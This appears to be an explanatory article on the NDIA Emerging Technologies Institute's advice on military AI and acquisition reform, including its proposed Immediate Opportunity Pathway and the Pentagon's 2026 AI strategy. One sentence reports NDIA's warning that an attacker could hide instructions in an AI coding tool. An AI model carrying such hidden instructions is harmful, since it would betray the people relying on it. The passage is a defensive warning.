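# The NDIA Emerging Technologies Institute on Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Defense

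## The Institute, its parent association and the Pentagon's AI offices

The Emerging Technologies Institute (ETI) is a research group that studies how the US military develops and buys new technology, including artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems. It belongs to the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), the trade association of American defense contractors. NDIA formally introduced it on July 26, 2021, according to Trimble's *NDIA Sets Up New Think Tank For Emerging Technologies*. The association had 1,700 member companies and 66,500 individual members in 2026, according to Aerospace America's *Arun Seraphin, director of NDIA's Emerging Technologies Institute*. The Institute writes for those members, Congress, and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025).

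AI and autonomy were two of eleven subjects on the fact sheet that reporters received at the launch. Others included biotechnology, space, and command, control and communications. In that last field, the Pentagon later pursued Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), its effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services and allies. Breaking Defense's *New NDIA Spin-Off Focuses On Building Next-Gen Tech Base For DoD* (2021) noted that the subjects matched the Pentagon's own list of priorities. The Institute has always divided its attention between AI and many other subjects, and most of its advice on AI appears in papers about purchasing, software, networks and drones.

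### Leadership, money and independence

The first executive director was Mark Lewis, who had just run technology modernization at the Pentagon. His deputy, Arun Seraphin, took over in 2023 when Lewis left for the Purdue Applied Research Institute. Seraphin had spent most of the previous two decades on the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee, working for two Democratic senators, with a period at the White House science office in between. While in government he helped expand Other Transaction Authority, a simplified way for the Pentagon to contract with companies. Much of the Institute's work concerns acquisition pathways, the sets of rules under which the Pentagon may develop and buy something, and Seraphin helped write some of those rules.

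At the launch, the advisory board included former officials and people from the association. Ellen Lord had been the Pentagon's head of acquisition, and Mac Thornberry had chaired the House Armed Services Committee as a Republican. Mitch Daniels was president of Purdue University, and Paul Madera had co-founded the investment firm Meritech. The other two members were Arnold Punaro, the chair of NDIA's board, and Dick McConn, its chairman emeritus. *National Defense Industrial Association's (NDIA) Emerging Technologies Institute (ETI)* (Chase, 2023) no longer lists McConn but adds John Hyten, a retired general who gave the keynote speech at the launch while vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

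The Institute's leaders have described its tie to NDIA in several ways. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Defense*, a slide briefing from before the launch, Lewis (2021) called the Institute "non-partisan" and placed it within NDIA's governance structure. Punaro called it an "independent affiliate" in NDIA's *Association Launches Emerging Technologies Institute*. A year later, in *Emerging Technologies Institute Marks First Birthday*, Lewis called it an "internal, non-partisan think tank". Hawk Carlisle, then NDIA's chief executive, expected a budget of $2 million to $4 million a year and told Censer (2021), in *NDIA launches Emerging Technologies Institute to provide analysis on innovation*, that sponsorships and grants would make the Institute self-sustaining "by 2026 or so".

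The Institute's claim to be nonpartisan is credible, since its leaders and advisers have worked for both parties. Its independence from industry is harder to credit. Lewis promised Censer that the Institute would not operate on behalf of any one industry or member, which leaves open whether it speaks for the membership as a whole. His own slides suggest that it partly does. He listed industry's need "to influence and set the national agenda" among the reasons for having an Institute. He also gave "countering recent (bad) utility studies" as a key issue on hypersonic weapons, so he had taken a side before the Institute published anything. Seraphin (2022), in *NDIA Emerging Technologies Institute*, assured an NDIA audience that the Institute was "independent and objective". In his slides a year later, Seraphin (2023) listed "deliver value to NDIA members" among its purposes, alongside providing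 a neutral forum.

The tie does not make the findings wrong, and Lewis also said that the Institute would help identify investments that make no sense rather than simply ask for more technology money. But the tie probably affects which questions the Institute asks. Seraphin told Aerospace America in 2026 that the Institute takes "signals" from its membership, the Pentagon and Congress, and that some ideas come from its own staff. As an example, he said the Pentagon wanted someone to work out how its plans could fit with those of venture capital and private equity (the magazine added that this was informal feedback and that the Pentagon had made no formal request). Each of those three groups buys, funds or sells military technology. This process should be good at finding obstacles to purchases, but it seems less likely to lead the Institute to ask whether the military should field a particular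 AI system at all.

### What the Institute issues

The Institute launched with its first report, *The Modernization Quandary*, based on a workshop of current and former Pentagon officials, congressional staff and acquisition experts. Breaking Defense reported that it called for an overhaul of the Pentagon's slow budgeting process, clearer rules on who owns data and intellectual property, and a "margin of failure" in the budgets of new programs. The report's advice was more about management than any one technology, and this is largely true of the Institute's later papers on AI.

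Some reports draw on more than a workshop. For a 2023 study of hypersonic supply chains, Seraphin's slides list eight working groups with 22 participants, further interviews, a university partner and a peer review committee. His first listed recommendation was for the Pentagon to give industry "a consistent demand signal", meaning to tell companies reliably what it plans to buy. That may well be right, but it is also what one would expect a contractors' association to want.

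The Institute also publishes shorter papers and workshop summaries, and it runs webinars and beginners' courses, which averaged about 125 live attendees in 2023. Its podcast, *Emerging Tech Horizons*, had reached 44 episodes by May of that year. Its 2023 annual conference combined technology briefings with panels on business opportunities. Podcast guests give their own views and workshop summaries record what participants thought, but statements NDIA makes in its own name, such as its 2024 comments to the Pentagon on AI, are the association's positions.

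NDIA publishes *National Defense* magazine, which carries columns by Institute staff and news about their work. Its coverage is a useful record of what the Institute did, but it is not independent evidence of how others received that work.

### From the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon offices that would act on advice about AI have changed name, rank or both every few years. The first was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon created in a memo of June 27, 2018, to develop AI technologies and put them into operational use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the center was under the department's chief information officer and had orders to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. Its early missions included predicting when equipment would need maintenance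 and helping with disaster relief.

In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered the Pentagon to create a successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Data, software and AI had been managed separately, and she wanted one senior official to strengthen and integrate them. The new office took in the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service, the Advana data platform and the chief data officer's role, according to Robertson and Demarest (2023), in *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden's executive order*. It also reported directly to the deputy secretary, a higher rank that Hicks said would leave it "empowered".

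That lasted until August 14, 2025, when her successor, Steve Feinberg, placed the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. CDAO (2025) announced that the move would accelerate the department's AI transformation, and supporters argued that it connected research with battlefield use. The Congressional Research Service called it "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, thought that it signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority", whatever the intent. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, offers a precedent for his concern. It once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said that this "impeded its influence". Congress then ordered the unit to report directly to the secretary. However, an extra layer of management between the AI office and the deputy secretary does less harm if the under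 secretary has influence with the secretary, and the under secretary's role has grown. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put most of the Pentagon's innovation offices under Emil Michael, who holds the post, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*. At the same time, Hegseth named Cameron Stanley to run the CDAO and issued a new military AI strategy.

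The Department of War's July 2026 memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, put one manager in charge of most unmanned and autonomous programs, but excluded existing major acquisition programs. The manager reports directly to the deputy secretary, which the AI office no longer does. Much of the interest in small drones is in "attritable" ones, which are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them in combat.

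In the latest change, the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) relayed the promise that programs and partnerships would continue uninterrupted. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, stressed that the new term does not mark a technical milestone or change existing AI regulations. She also found that the office's website now names only two officials, and that spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, its main software for command and intelligence. The office is presumably still under research and engineering, where GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report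 by Congress's auditors, placed it in October 2026.

Recommendations that the Institute's papers address to the JAIC or the CDAO may now have a different recipient, with more or less authority than the original one.

### Lewis's 2021 inventory of AI problems

Lewis gave his briefing at an NDIA conference on AI on March 23, 2021, four months before the Institute's formal launch. It contains the Institute's first list of problems with military AI. He began by noting near-universal agreement that AI would matter for defense and keen interest in bringing in commercial products. The first problem he listed was vocabulary: "What's AI? What's ML? Is it the same as autonomy?"

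AI and autonomy are separate concepts. According to GAO, the Pentagon uses "AI" to mean the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. Machine learning (ML) is the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data. An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions without continuous human control. Project Maven, which finds objects in images and video and directs analysts to them, is AI with little autonomy of this kind. A landmine has autonomy without AI, and Seraphin has called landmines "a form of primitive autonomy".

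Lewis thought the confusion cost money. He wrote that poor general understanding "leads to bad investments" and that too many programs invoked AI as a catch-all solution, with "no easy accounting" of them. He names no bad investment in the slides, so the first claim rests on his authority, which is considerable given the job he had just left. The second claim has more support. Robertson and Demarest cite a tally of more than 685 AI-related ventures at the Pentagon in early 2021, while GAO cites 378 AI "use cases" in February 2026. Because these are different units, the counts don't show whether military AI grew or shrank in between.

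His other two items were workforce and "real (perceived) ethical issues". The second phrase is unclear, and he may have meant to leave open how many of the issues were real. GAO was still reporting workforce problems in 2026, this time among the staff responsible for carrying out the Pentagon's rules on responsible AI.

Another slide listed obstacles common to all new technology. One was test and evaluation, the trials and analysis that show whether a system works and is safe, both before and after the military fields it. Another was the "valley of death", the gap in which a working prototype fails to become a funded program. Lewis thought "mountain" was the better word.

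### "Policy Considerations for Artificial Intelligence"

The ethical item on Lewis's list became a separate project. Seraphin's 2023 slides list "Policy Considerations for Artificial Intelligence", a study of how technical specialists, the military and policymakers could best support a regulatory framework. He planned to publish it in a journal of the Carnegie Council, in *National Defense*, and as a stand-alone paper. Seraphin and Wilson Miles, a colleague at the Institute, published the journal article, *Toward a Balanced Approach*, in 2023, but the stand-alone paper does not seem to have appeared.

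They argue that a workable framework for lethal autonomous weapons is possible if the three groups talk to each other early and keep talking. They complain that the process usually starts with a requirement, the military's formal statement of a capability it needs. Officials sometimes write requirements without much contact with policymakers or engineers.

Two case studies support the thesis. In 2014 the US government paused funding for "gain-of-function" research, which can alter a pathogen's ability to cause disease. The term was so broad that the pause also stopped some work on seasonal flu vaccines, and narrowing the oversight to a small, risky subset took public symposiums and a three-year review. The F-35 fighter is the more successful case. Its program office brings together engineers, military users and policy experts from the partner countries, and they agree on changes such as a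 drag chute for Norway's icy runways or a larger radar signature on exported aircraft.

The first case is a good warning about loose definitions. The second proves less than Seraphin and Miles want, because every party to the F-35 program wanted the aircraft to exist and only had to agree on the terms. In the argument over autonomous weapons, some governments and campaigners want a ban, and more dialogue may only make that disagreement clearer. Seraphin and Miles also say they picked these cases because they clearly show dialogue shaping outcomes, so the cases can illustrate the thesis but not test it.

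The article's better material comes from interviews with twelve experts. They saw no agreed technical boundary between autonomous and semiautonomous weapons, and they expected autonomy to arrive piecemeal, through routine upgrades to software and subsystems. If so, regulators will rarely have a new "autonomous system" to approve or reject, and a weapon that passed review as semiautonomous could become autonomous through successive updates. Seraphin and Miles conclude that officials must assess such systems continuously, which is probably the article's most useful point. The experts also wanted rules for training data, including synthetic data, because biased data can lead a system to misidentify a target. They wanted debate about realistic missions, where simulation can quantify the risk.

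The interviewees did not object to policy constraints in principle. This deserves some weight because it is mildly surprising from a group with strong industry ties (according to the project slide, they came from NDIA's membership). But Seraphin and Miles chose people who had built autonomous systems or helped write AI policy for defense, and neither criterion would bring in many opponents of the weapons.

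The article's recommendations are mostly about process. The Pentagon should bring the different groups together, train the people who write requirements, and set up cross-functional teams to write policies that distinguish between situations such as peacekeeping and high-intensity combat. It should pay for research on explainable AI, on faster ways for operators to take back control, and on tests for systems that keep learning. The government should also discuss ethical use with partners and "peer competitors". The article's own evidence weakens this last recommendation. It describes China and Russia as having a record of not weighing the same ethical issues, and it reports that no method exists for inspecting a deployed system for compliance. An international agreement would have to solve both problems. The proposed research on testing might eventually help the United States check its own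 systems, but it would not give countries a way to check each other's.

Seraphin and Miles also do not say which uses of autonomy they would forbid, and Seraphin did not specify any in his 2026 interview. He again called for a discussion among the lawyer, the military user and the technologist, this time at a "four-sided table" where the company that builds and sells the AI has its own side.

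## The 2024 report on adopting new technology faster

On November 22, 2024, the Institute published a report whose main recommendation is that the military should be able to buy some things before anyone has written a requirement for them. A year earlier, in their article on autonomous weapons, Seraphin and Miles had complained that officials often write requirements without talking enough to engineers or policymakers. Their co-authors on the report were Jacob Winn, a colleague at the Institute, and Tom Driggers, a Marine Corps acquisition official who had worked there on an exchange program. Winn, Miles and Seraphin had presented an abridged version, *Accelerating the Adoption of Emerging Capabilities* (2024), at the Naval Postgraduate School that spring.

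The abridged version contains little about AI. Winn and colleagues write, without citing a source, that "many also feel" the Pentagon lags parts of the commercial sector in using it. But their proposal would cover AI products, and their central question of how much process the military can safely skip has since become the main point of debate in Pentagon AI policy.

### Three fast programs

The team asked which features of past rapid programs could become part of ordinary purchasing, and how the Pentagon could prepare for urgent needs. Miles (2024) listed the evidence in a slide briefing that shares the report's title, *Accelerating the Adoption of Emerging Capabilities*. The team interviewed acquisition officials involved in the cases, technical specialists and former Pentagon leaders. It also reviewed federal law and the Adaptive Acquisition Framework, the Pentagon's set of six acquisition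 pathways, and sent its work to outside reviewers. The abridged version doesn't give the number of interviewees or attribute particular claims to them.

According to Miles's speaker notes, the team started with an "intuition" that past successes had not worked like the existing pathways, and concluded that there was room for another pathway. Policy research is often done this way, but the cases probably served more to develop the idea than to test it.

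The earliest case is the Massive Ordnance Air Blast bomb (MOAB), which the Air Force Research Laboratory developed in a few months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The requirements amounted to a weight of about 18,500 pounds and GPS navigation. To limit the number of "science projects", the team reused much of a Vietnam-era bomb and took steering parts from an existing guidance kit, so only the fins and casing were truly new. An urgent-need notice let the team skip the usual analysis of alternatives, and the first operational test came less than a year after the program formally began.

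Winn and colleagues also credit the speed partly to a top-priority rating for materials, but they date the rating to 2007, four years after the invasion and too late to have sped up the original development. The Air Force did not drop a MOAB in combat until 2017, so the case is better evidence of fast delivery than of a pressing need.

The Mine-Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle (MRAP) is a stronger case. Roadside bombs and other explosives caused 75% of casualties in the mid-2000s, and the Pentagon fielded more than 16,000 of these armored trucks between February 2007 and October 2009. The initial requirements document was only a few pages long. The Pentagon gave contracts to nine companies and agreed to buy at least four vehicles from each for evaluation. Troops were in daily contact with the program office, whose staff took part in medical autopsies to understand what the blasts did. New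 variants often went into production overnight. The office knew faster testing could expose troops to more risk, but judged them better off with an imperfect truck than with the vehicles they had. It still kept the formal review of whether the technology was ready.

The full report adds Operation Warp Speed, the US government's program for COVID-19 vaccines. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, an economics working paper, credits the program with cutting vaccine development from a typical ten years to ten months. In *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*, Robertson and Wu (2023) advise checking the state of the underlying science before copying the program. Their advice supports the Institute's emphasis on mature technology. In a 2024 NDIA magazine column, *To Field Emerging Technologies, Keep Adjusting Policy*, Winn similarly concluded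 from all three cases that money and manufacturing capacity can move quickly when a ready technology has political support and a clear use.

### Six principles

The table sets the report's six principles beside the evidence from the bomb and the trucks.

| Principle | MOAB | MRAP |
|---|---|---|
| High-level support | Regular contact with the defense secretary's office | Backing from the White House and Congress |
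| Few policy or regulatory hurdles | Urgent-need status removed several reviews | Purchases began before a systems engineering plan existed |
| Available funding | Existing Air Force research and procurement budgets | "Colorless" money, usable for research, purchases or upkeep |
| Mature technology | An older bomb and an existing guidance kit | Hull and armor knowledge from South Africa's Casspir |
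| Manufacturable at the required scale | A small number of bombs, mostly from existing parts | Several manufacturers, and an early search for foreign steel and tires |
| Suitable for operational use | Existing procedures for transport and delivery | Constant changes in response to troops |

The support is uneven. Suitability for use is supposed to mean little new training or disruption to logistics. The bomb fits that description, but the abridged version gives no evidence on either point for the MRAPs. No single company could build enough MRAPs at the start, so the Pentagon had to create much of the manufacturing capacity it needed.

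A larger problem is that all three cases are successes. Winn and colleagues write that the six conditions "appear necessary", but without slow programs for comparison it is hard to tell which of them made the difference. The KC-46 tanker, which their introduction mentions, would have been a good comparison. It is a version of the Boeing 767 airliner, which was mature and already in production, yet the tanker still took more than eight years from selection to first delivery. Studying what the tanker program lacked would have tested the other conditions.

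Urgency is also missing from the six principles, although Winn and colleagues list it first for both the bomb and the trucks. The high-level support, waivers and money all seem to have followed from it. Winn and colleagues concede that outside an emergency there are "exceedingly few situations" in which all six principles hold at once. Driggers, in *Learning Lessons from MRAP, Operation Warp Speed*, had asked whether such models could work without a crisis. We can't tell from these cases, because each involved a crisis.

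### The Immediate Opportunity Pathway

The report's proposed substitute for a crisis is an official whose job is to look for useful technology. The "Immediate Opportunity Pathway" would work as follows:

1. A senior technology officer in each service looks for commercial or military prototypes that could help troops, whether or not a requirement exists. The officer might be the principal technology transition advisor, a post that Congress created in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024.
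2. The service buys a few prototypes under existing authorities, and the vendor gets a series of contracts tied to technical milestones.
3. Troops try the prototype and decide whether it helps their mission.
4. If it does, the service immediately buys a limited number for a short deployment. Miles's slides allow less than six months for this part of the pathway.
5. Meanwhile the technology officer works with commanders to write and validate a requirement, based on what the troops have learned.
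6. The product enters rapid fielding under the existing "middle tier" pathway, which lasts up to five years, and then long-term support.

Miles called this a "push", as opposed to the "pull" of a requirement. He thought useful products in small Pentagon offices or the commercial sector often have no constituency to bring them into the system.

To be eligible, a product would need to reach at least level 4 on the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technology readiness, which normally means that its basic components work together in a laboratory. That requirement is surprisingly low for a proposal that calls for mature technology and deployment within six months. In his slides, Miles described candidates as "much more mature" than those in the middle tier, which is probably closer to what the team intended.

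Funding is a harder problem. If the officer finds a product while the Pentagon is drafting its annual budget, the service can include a request for it. If the budget has already gone to Congress, the Pentagon can ask the committees to adjust it, or it can shift money from another purpose, which is called reprogramming. At other times the service could turn to a fund such as APFIT (Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies), which Miles called a last resort. But the president normally sends the budget to Congress months before the fiscal year begins in October, so newly appropriated money would usually arrive too late for a six-month schedule. Of these sources, only reprogramming and APFIT look fast enough.

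Two of the report's other financial recommendations would help existing programs even if nobody created the pathway. Winn and colleagues want Congress to let program managers move up to $25 million of research money without its prior approval. They also want research accounts to be able to pay for small initial production runs, so that a program with a working prototype doesn't have to wait for next year's procurement money.

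The report also recommends that the Pentagon keep a database of successful research projects and that the service laboratories name candidates for rapid development each year. Each service should set aside money to turn research into prototypes. Staff should rotate between laboratories, purchasing offices and operational units. The Pentagon should also study how to shape markets and more often use "commercial solutions openings", a simplified way to solicit commercial products. Winn and colleagues add that buying plans should appear in public budget documents, which companies trust more than strategies and speeches. The Institute made the same request for a clear demand signal about hypersonic weapons.

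### Two objections

Miles expected people to say that the Pentagon already has enough pathways. He replied that neither the urgent pathway nor the middle tier suits a ready product that nobody has asked for, because the first requires a declared operational need and the second takes less mature products. That gap is real, but he did not show that it does the military much harm. The report lists seven existing legal authorities for buying quickly, including one that lets the Pentagon buy from any source for experiments, and finds that such authorities "tend to go underused". Cautious officials could neglect a new pathway in the same way. The best answer is probably that the new pathway would make a named person responsible for using it.

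He also expected the objection that a purchase without a requirement "just shouldn't happen". He answered that "push" testing would add something valuable, within limits. The officer would have to be highly selective, the sums would be fairly low, and formal policy would set the criteria. He invited suggestions for further guardrails.

This seems adequate for a better radio battery but less convincing for software that recommends targets, because writing a requirement is one of the points when someone can ask whether the military should have a capability at all. On this pathway, that question would come up after troops had used the product and the vendor had a contract. Winn and colleagues also count "ethical" and "treaty obligations" among the possible hurdles, and say that overcoming them "expeditiously" will require high-level support. A year earlier, two of the same people had argued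 for bringing policymakers into such decisions early.

### An AI product on the pathway

A hypothetical example helps show where AI would strain the design. Suppose a company sells software that listens to fire crews' radio traffic and keeps a running log of who is where and what they need. An Army technology officer sees it during a wildfire and thinks a battalion's staff could use it. The Army pays for a trial, with milestones for accuracy in heavy noise and for working without an internet connection. After six weeks of exercises, the staff officers like it, and the Army buys licenses for one deployed brigade.

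In the fourth month, the company replaces the language model inside the product. The new model handles accents better but occasionally drops the word "no", so it logs "no casualties" as "casualties". The officers who approved the software never tried this version, and the requirement they are helping to write is based on their experience with the old one.

The principle of mature technology is the hardest to carry over, because a model's maturity applies only to a particular version and an update can undo it. A MOAB does not change in this way after its test. Suitability for use is also harder to judge. Staff officers can tell within weeks whether the log saves them time, but a short trial is unlikely to reveal rare errors, which is a problem for test and evaluation.

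High-level support carries over to software largely unchanged. Flexible funding probably matters more for software than for trucks, since the same engineers develop, repair and improve a product at the same time. The policy hurdles differ, such as getting permission to run on a military network and access to data. Copying software costs almost nothing, so computing power and support staff limit how widely it can be used.

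The MRAP is the most useful precedent, because it also kept changing in service. The program analyzed every roadside blast in the theater and passed the results to its engineers. An AI program could do the same with serious errors, but Winn and colleagues include no step for rechecking a product after an update. They also send every successful prototype to the middle tier, although the Pentagon has had a separate pathway for software since 2020.

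### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's military AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) takes the case for speed much further. It is one of three coordinated memos dated January 9, 2026, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" force and seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". A third, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. Each project has a single leader and reports monthly, and its intended users had six months to carry out a first demonstration.

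Hegseth also told the CDAO to arrange for the latest AI models to reach the force within 30 days of public release, and made meeting that deadline a primary criterion for buying models. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in law. Offices that refuse the CDAO's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days. AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomy face a review of their funding.

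Much of the strategy matches the Institute's principles, including its senior backing, fewer hurdles, flexible money and quick feedback from users in the field. The two differ on how mature a technology should be before it is adopted and how many people should get it at first. The MOAB team avoided new components wherever it could, whereas Hegseth wants the newest model almost as soon as it comes out. A six-month trial on the Institute's pathway could span several model updates under his 30-day rule. The pathway would also start with a few users, while GenAI.mil is meant for nearly everyone.

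Hegseth defended the pace by writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which could mean models that behave as intended or agreement among Pentagon offices. Either way, the MRAP program gives his argument only limited support. Its managers compared a specific new truck with specific old vehicles in which troops were dying, and that comparison favored moving fast. Hegseth applied the same conclusion to military AI in general, where waiting a month for a better-tested model may do great harm in drone defense and almost none in office software.

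Hegseth named testing among the "blockers" to eliminate. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that he called such barriers "operational risks" in a speech three days later. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption and ignores reliability. The worry is reasonable because usage is much easier to count than impact, but the criticism is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact" and said that they and usage figures would largely decide future funding. Congress still sets some limits. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's guide for program managers, presents the 30-day rule alongside binding provisions in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act that the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive.

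### Uptake and reception

The full report came with draft bill language, according to NDIA's *Fast-Tracking the Future* (2024), but neither Congress nor the Pentagon appears to have adopted the Immediate Opportunity Pathway. Several later reforms resemble parts of it.

The biggest change was to requirements. In August 2025 Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered an end to the joint requirements process that the pathway would have bypassed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* reported that the services would set their own requirements again after 22 years, while a joint council would rank "Key Operational Problems" each year. Feinberg's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* also set up a Joint Acceleration Reserve and an office to run experiments. An opinion article in Breaking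 Defense (2025) described the reserve as money the Pentagon can direct, within the current budget year, to products that have done well in experiments. That would address the pathway's funding problem fairly directly.

The experiments office was still new in 2026. *For Industry Partners*, a page from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, OUSW(R&E), gave August 2026 as the earliest date for the first awards and said staff were still building the formal funding and contracting routes.

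The closest match in Congress is BOOST, a program in the fiscal 2026 act. The House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform Legislative Summary* describes its purpose as aligning promising technologies with operational needs. It belongs to the Defense Innovation Unit, whereas the Institute wanted an officer in each service. The Army has a similar effort, the Accelerated Capability Events, which Harper (2026) covered in October in *Army playing 'ACEs' to meet commanders' capability needs*. Most of these efforts start from a commander's problem and then look for technology, so they are closer to "pull" than to the "push" Miles had in mind.

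Many people had been recommending similar reforms for years, so the resemblance alone is not enough to credit the Institute with them. *Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System*, an analysis of the Pentagon's November 2025 acquisition overhaul by people who helped shape it, mentions "many preceding commissions, panels, and recommendations".

The report seems to have received almost no independent coverage. SOFX's *Unpacking the Inefficiencies in Military Tech Acquisition* briefly summarized the study while it was still in progress. It noted the Institute's plan to propose a new pathway but did not assess whether one would work.

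## Advice on software, testing, data and workforce, 2023 to 2024

The Institute's 2024 report on faster purchasing has no step for rechecking an AI product after an update. "Coding the Future", the Institute's July 2023 report on software research, and a July 2024 letter about AI from NDIA to the Pentagon cover testing more fully. Both also discuss the skilled staff that AI programs need, and the letter covers data at length.

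### "Coding the Future"

The report summarizes a workshop that the Institute held in November 2022 with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the Pentagon's federally funded research center for software. According to Seraphin's 2023 slides, the 25 attendees came from industry, universities, the US government and allied countries. Google, Palantir, Rebellion Defense and Northrop Grumman took part. Thomas Simms, a Pentagon engineering official, wrote the foreword.

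The main recommendation was a new Pentagon advisory board on software science and technology. Bennet's short trade-press notice, *NDIA Institute Releases Report on Software Opportunities to Modernize DOD* (2023), also puts it first. The Pentagon already had plenty of advice. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) reprints a table of 37 earlier studies. GAO's *Software Acquisition* (2023) found that the Pentagon had at least partly carried out all the recommendations its science and innovation committees had made a few years before, but had not fully established a software workforce. Another board would probably help most by tracking unfinished reforms like that one.

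NDIA's announcement lists six other recommendations. They include ranking the Pentagon's long-term software needs and basing research spending on that ranking. NDIA also recommends automating work on "technical debt", the extra labor that old code and past shortcuts cause, and streamlining the "authority to operate", the formal permission a program needs before it can run on a military network.

Only one recommendation mentions AI. It calls for whatever would enable "the maximum possible use of commercially-driven AI-enabled tools". This was good foresight for a workshop held in the month ChatGPT came out, and NDIA (2024) later described coding as "increasingly performed by AI". But "maximum possible use" is a poor goal for tools that need so much checking. NDIA's letter that year warned that an attacker could hide instructions in an AI coding tool unless contractors and the Pentagon reviewed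 the source code of the first version and every later patch. Many commercial vendors would refuse to hand over their source code. Even if they agreed, reading it would not reveal what the underlying model had learned, so the Pentagon would also have to test how the tool behaves.

The most useful recommendation for AI is probably the last, to explore common standards for the evidence that developers must provide about their software. Suppose a company sells software that spots vehicles in drone video. The Army might accept a test on the company's own footage, while the Navy insists on new footage shot in fog. A common standard would specify which conditions the test must cover and how many errors are acceptable, so the company would only have to provide the evidence once. The standard would also have to specify who runs the test and who sees the results, and buyers and sellers have different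 interests on those questions.

The workshop recommended retaining in-house experts and adding a "leavening" of people on rotation from commercial companies. Rotations quickly bring in current skills, but they also place people from potential suppliers inside the buying organization, so rotations need firm rules on who may advise on which contract.

### A trial of shared maintenance data

In December 2022, a month after the software workshop, the Institute and NDIA's logistics division held a workshop on sharing data for condition-based maintenance, in which sensors and software indicate when a part needs attention. According to Kaplan's *Logistics Data*, the premise was that the data needed for better analysis is spread across different organizations. More than 50 people from government and industry attended and agreed with the idea of a pilot meant to show that they could overcome the barriers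 to sharing data and get better results.

The agenda from NDIA (2022) covered what would induce data owners to take part, which policies the Pentagon might have to waive, and what limits the sharing should have. These questions are hard even in a simple case. An engine maker might have the design data and vibration records, while the Army has the repair history. A model trained on both could predict failures that neither side could predict alone, but the engine maker might fear that a competitor could learn its designs from the model. The workshop was right to propose a trial, because agreeing that sharing is good does not settle who may use the resulting model.

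### NDIA's 2024 letter

In May 2024 the Pentagon's industrial base policy office asked the public how it could help defense contractors adopt AI. NDIA replied on July 22, the last day for comments. NDIA signed the letter and did not mention the Institute, so the advice is from NDIA rather than the Institute.

NDIA first asked for a clear, common definition of AI, using work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It argued that "AI" covers everything from simple search functions to complex threat prediction, so companies cannot give useful advice on investment until they know which the Pentagon means. Lewis had complained about the same confusion in 2021. NDIA also wanted the Pentagon to name the missions where it most wants AI and those where it does not want it. Later in the letter, NDIA called the lack of policy guidelines the greatest current barrier to adoption.

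The letter is less clear about what rules should replace the uncertainty. NDIA supported a "voluntary risk-based, use-case-specific approach" and called general regulation impractical, but it also objected to "a patchwork of different regulations depending on the agency or use-case". A common framework that sorts uses by risk might satisfy both requests, but NDIA did not explicitly propose one. Its advice on models has a similar tension. NDIA wanted the Pentagon to prefer commercial products to government-specific ones, yet also to consider building its own large models because relying on commercial ones "creates risk and dependencies". This is probably because the letter combines comments from members with different businesses.

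NDIA also complained that the licenses of all major open models forbade defense use, and asked the Pentagon to negotiate an end to the restriction. The complaint was overstated, since Mistral had already released models under a license with no such restriction. A larger dispute later arose over companies' usage limits, which the January 2026 AI strategy rejects. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes a standoff with Anthropic over whether the company could bar the Pentagon from using its model to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or operate autonomous weapons.

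Some of NDIA's advice was more cautious than one might expect from contractors. It wanted clear rules on when a high-risk system needs a responsible human in the loop, and designs that let an AI model shut down without disabling everything else. It also wanted a human "over the loop" of AI-enabled systems for the foreseeable future, to ensure that weapons comply with humanitarian law. It asked the Pentagon to lead an "honest assessment" of which AI capabilities were mature, and warned that AI might be "over-promising and under-delivering". AI has improved a great deal since 2024, so that warning is dated, but an assessment is still sensible.

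### Who owns the data and the model

NDIA wanted the Pentagon to store all the data its systems generate, make it searchable in one place, and open it to contractors. It was much more protective of companies' data. It criticized the Pentagon's "take-all" approach to intellectual property and suggested that industry should normally own the models it trains, with license terms that recognize the value of both the government's data and private investment.

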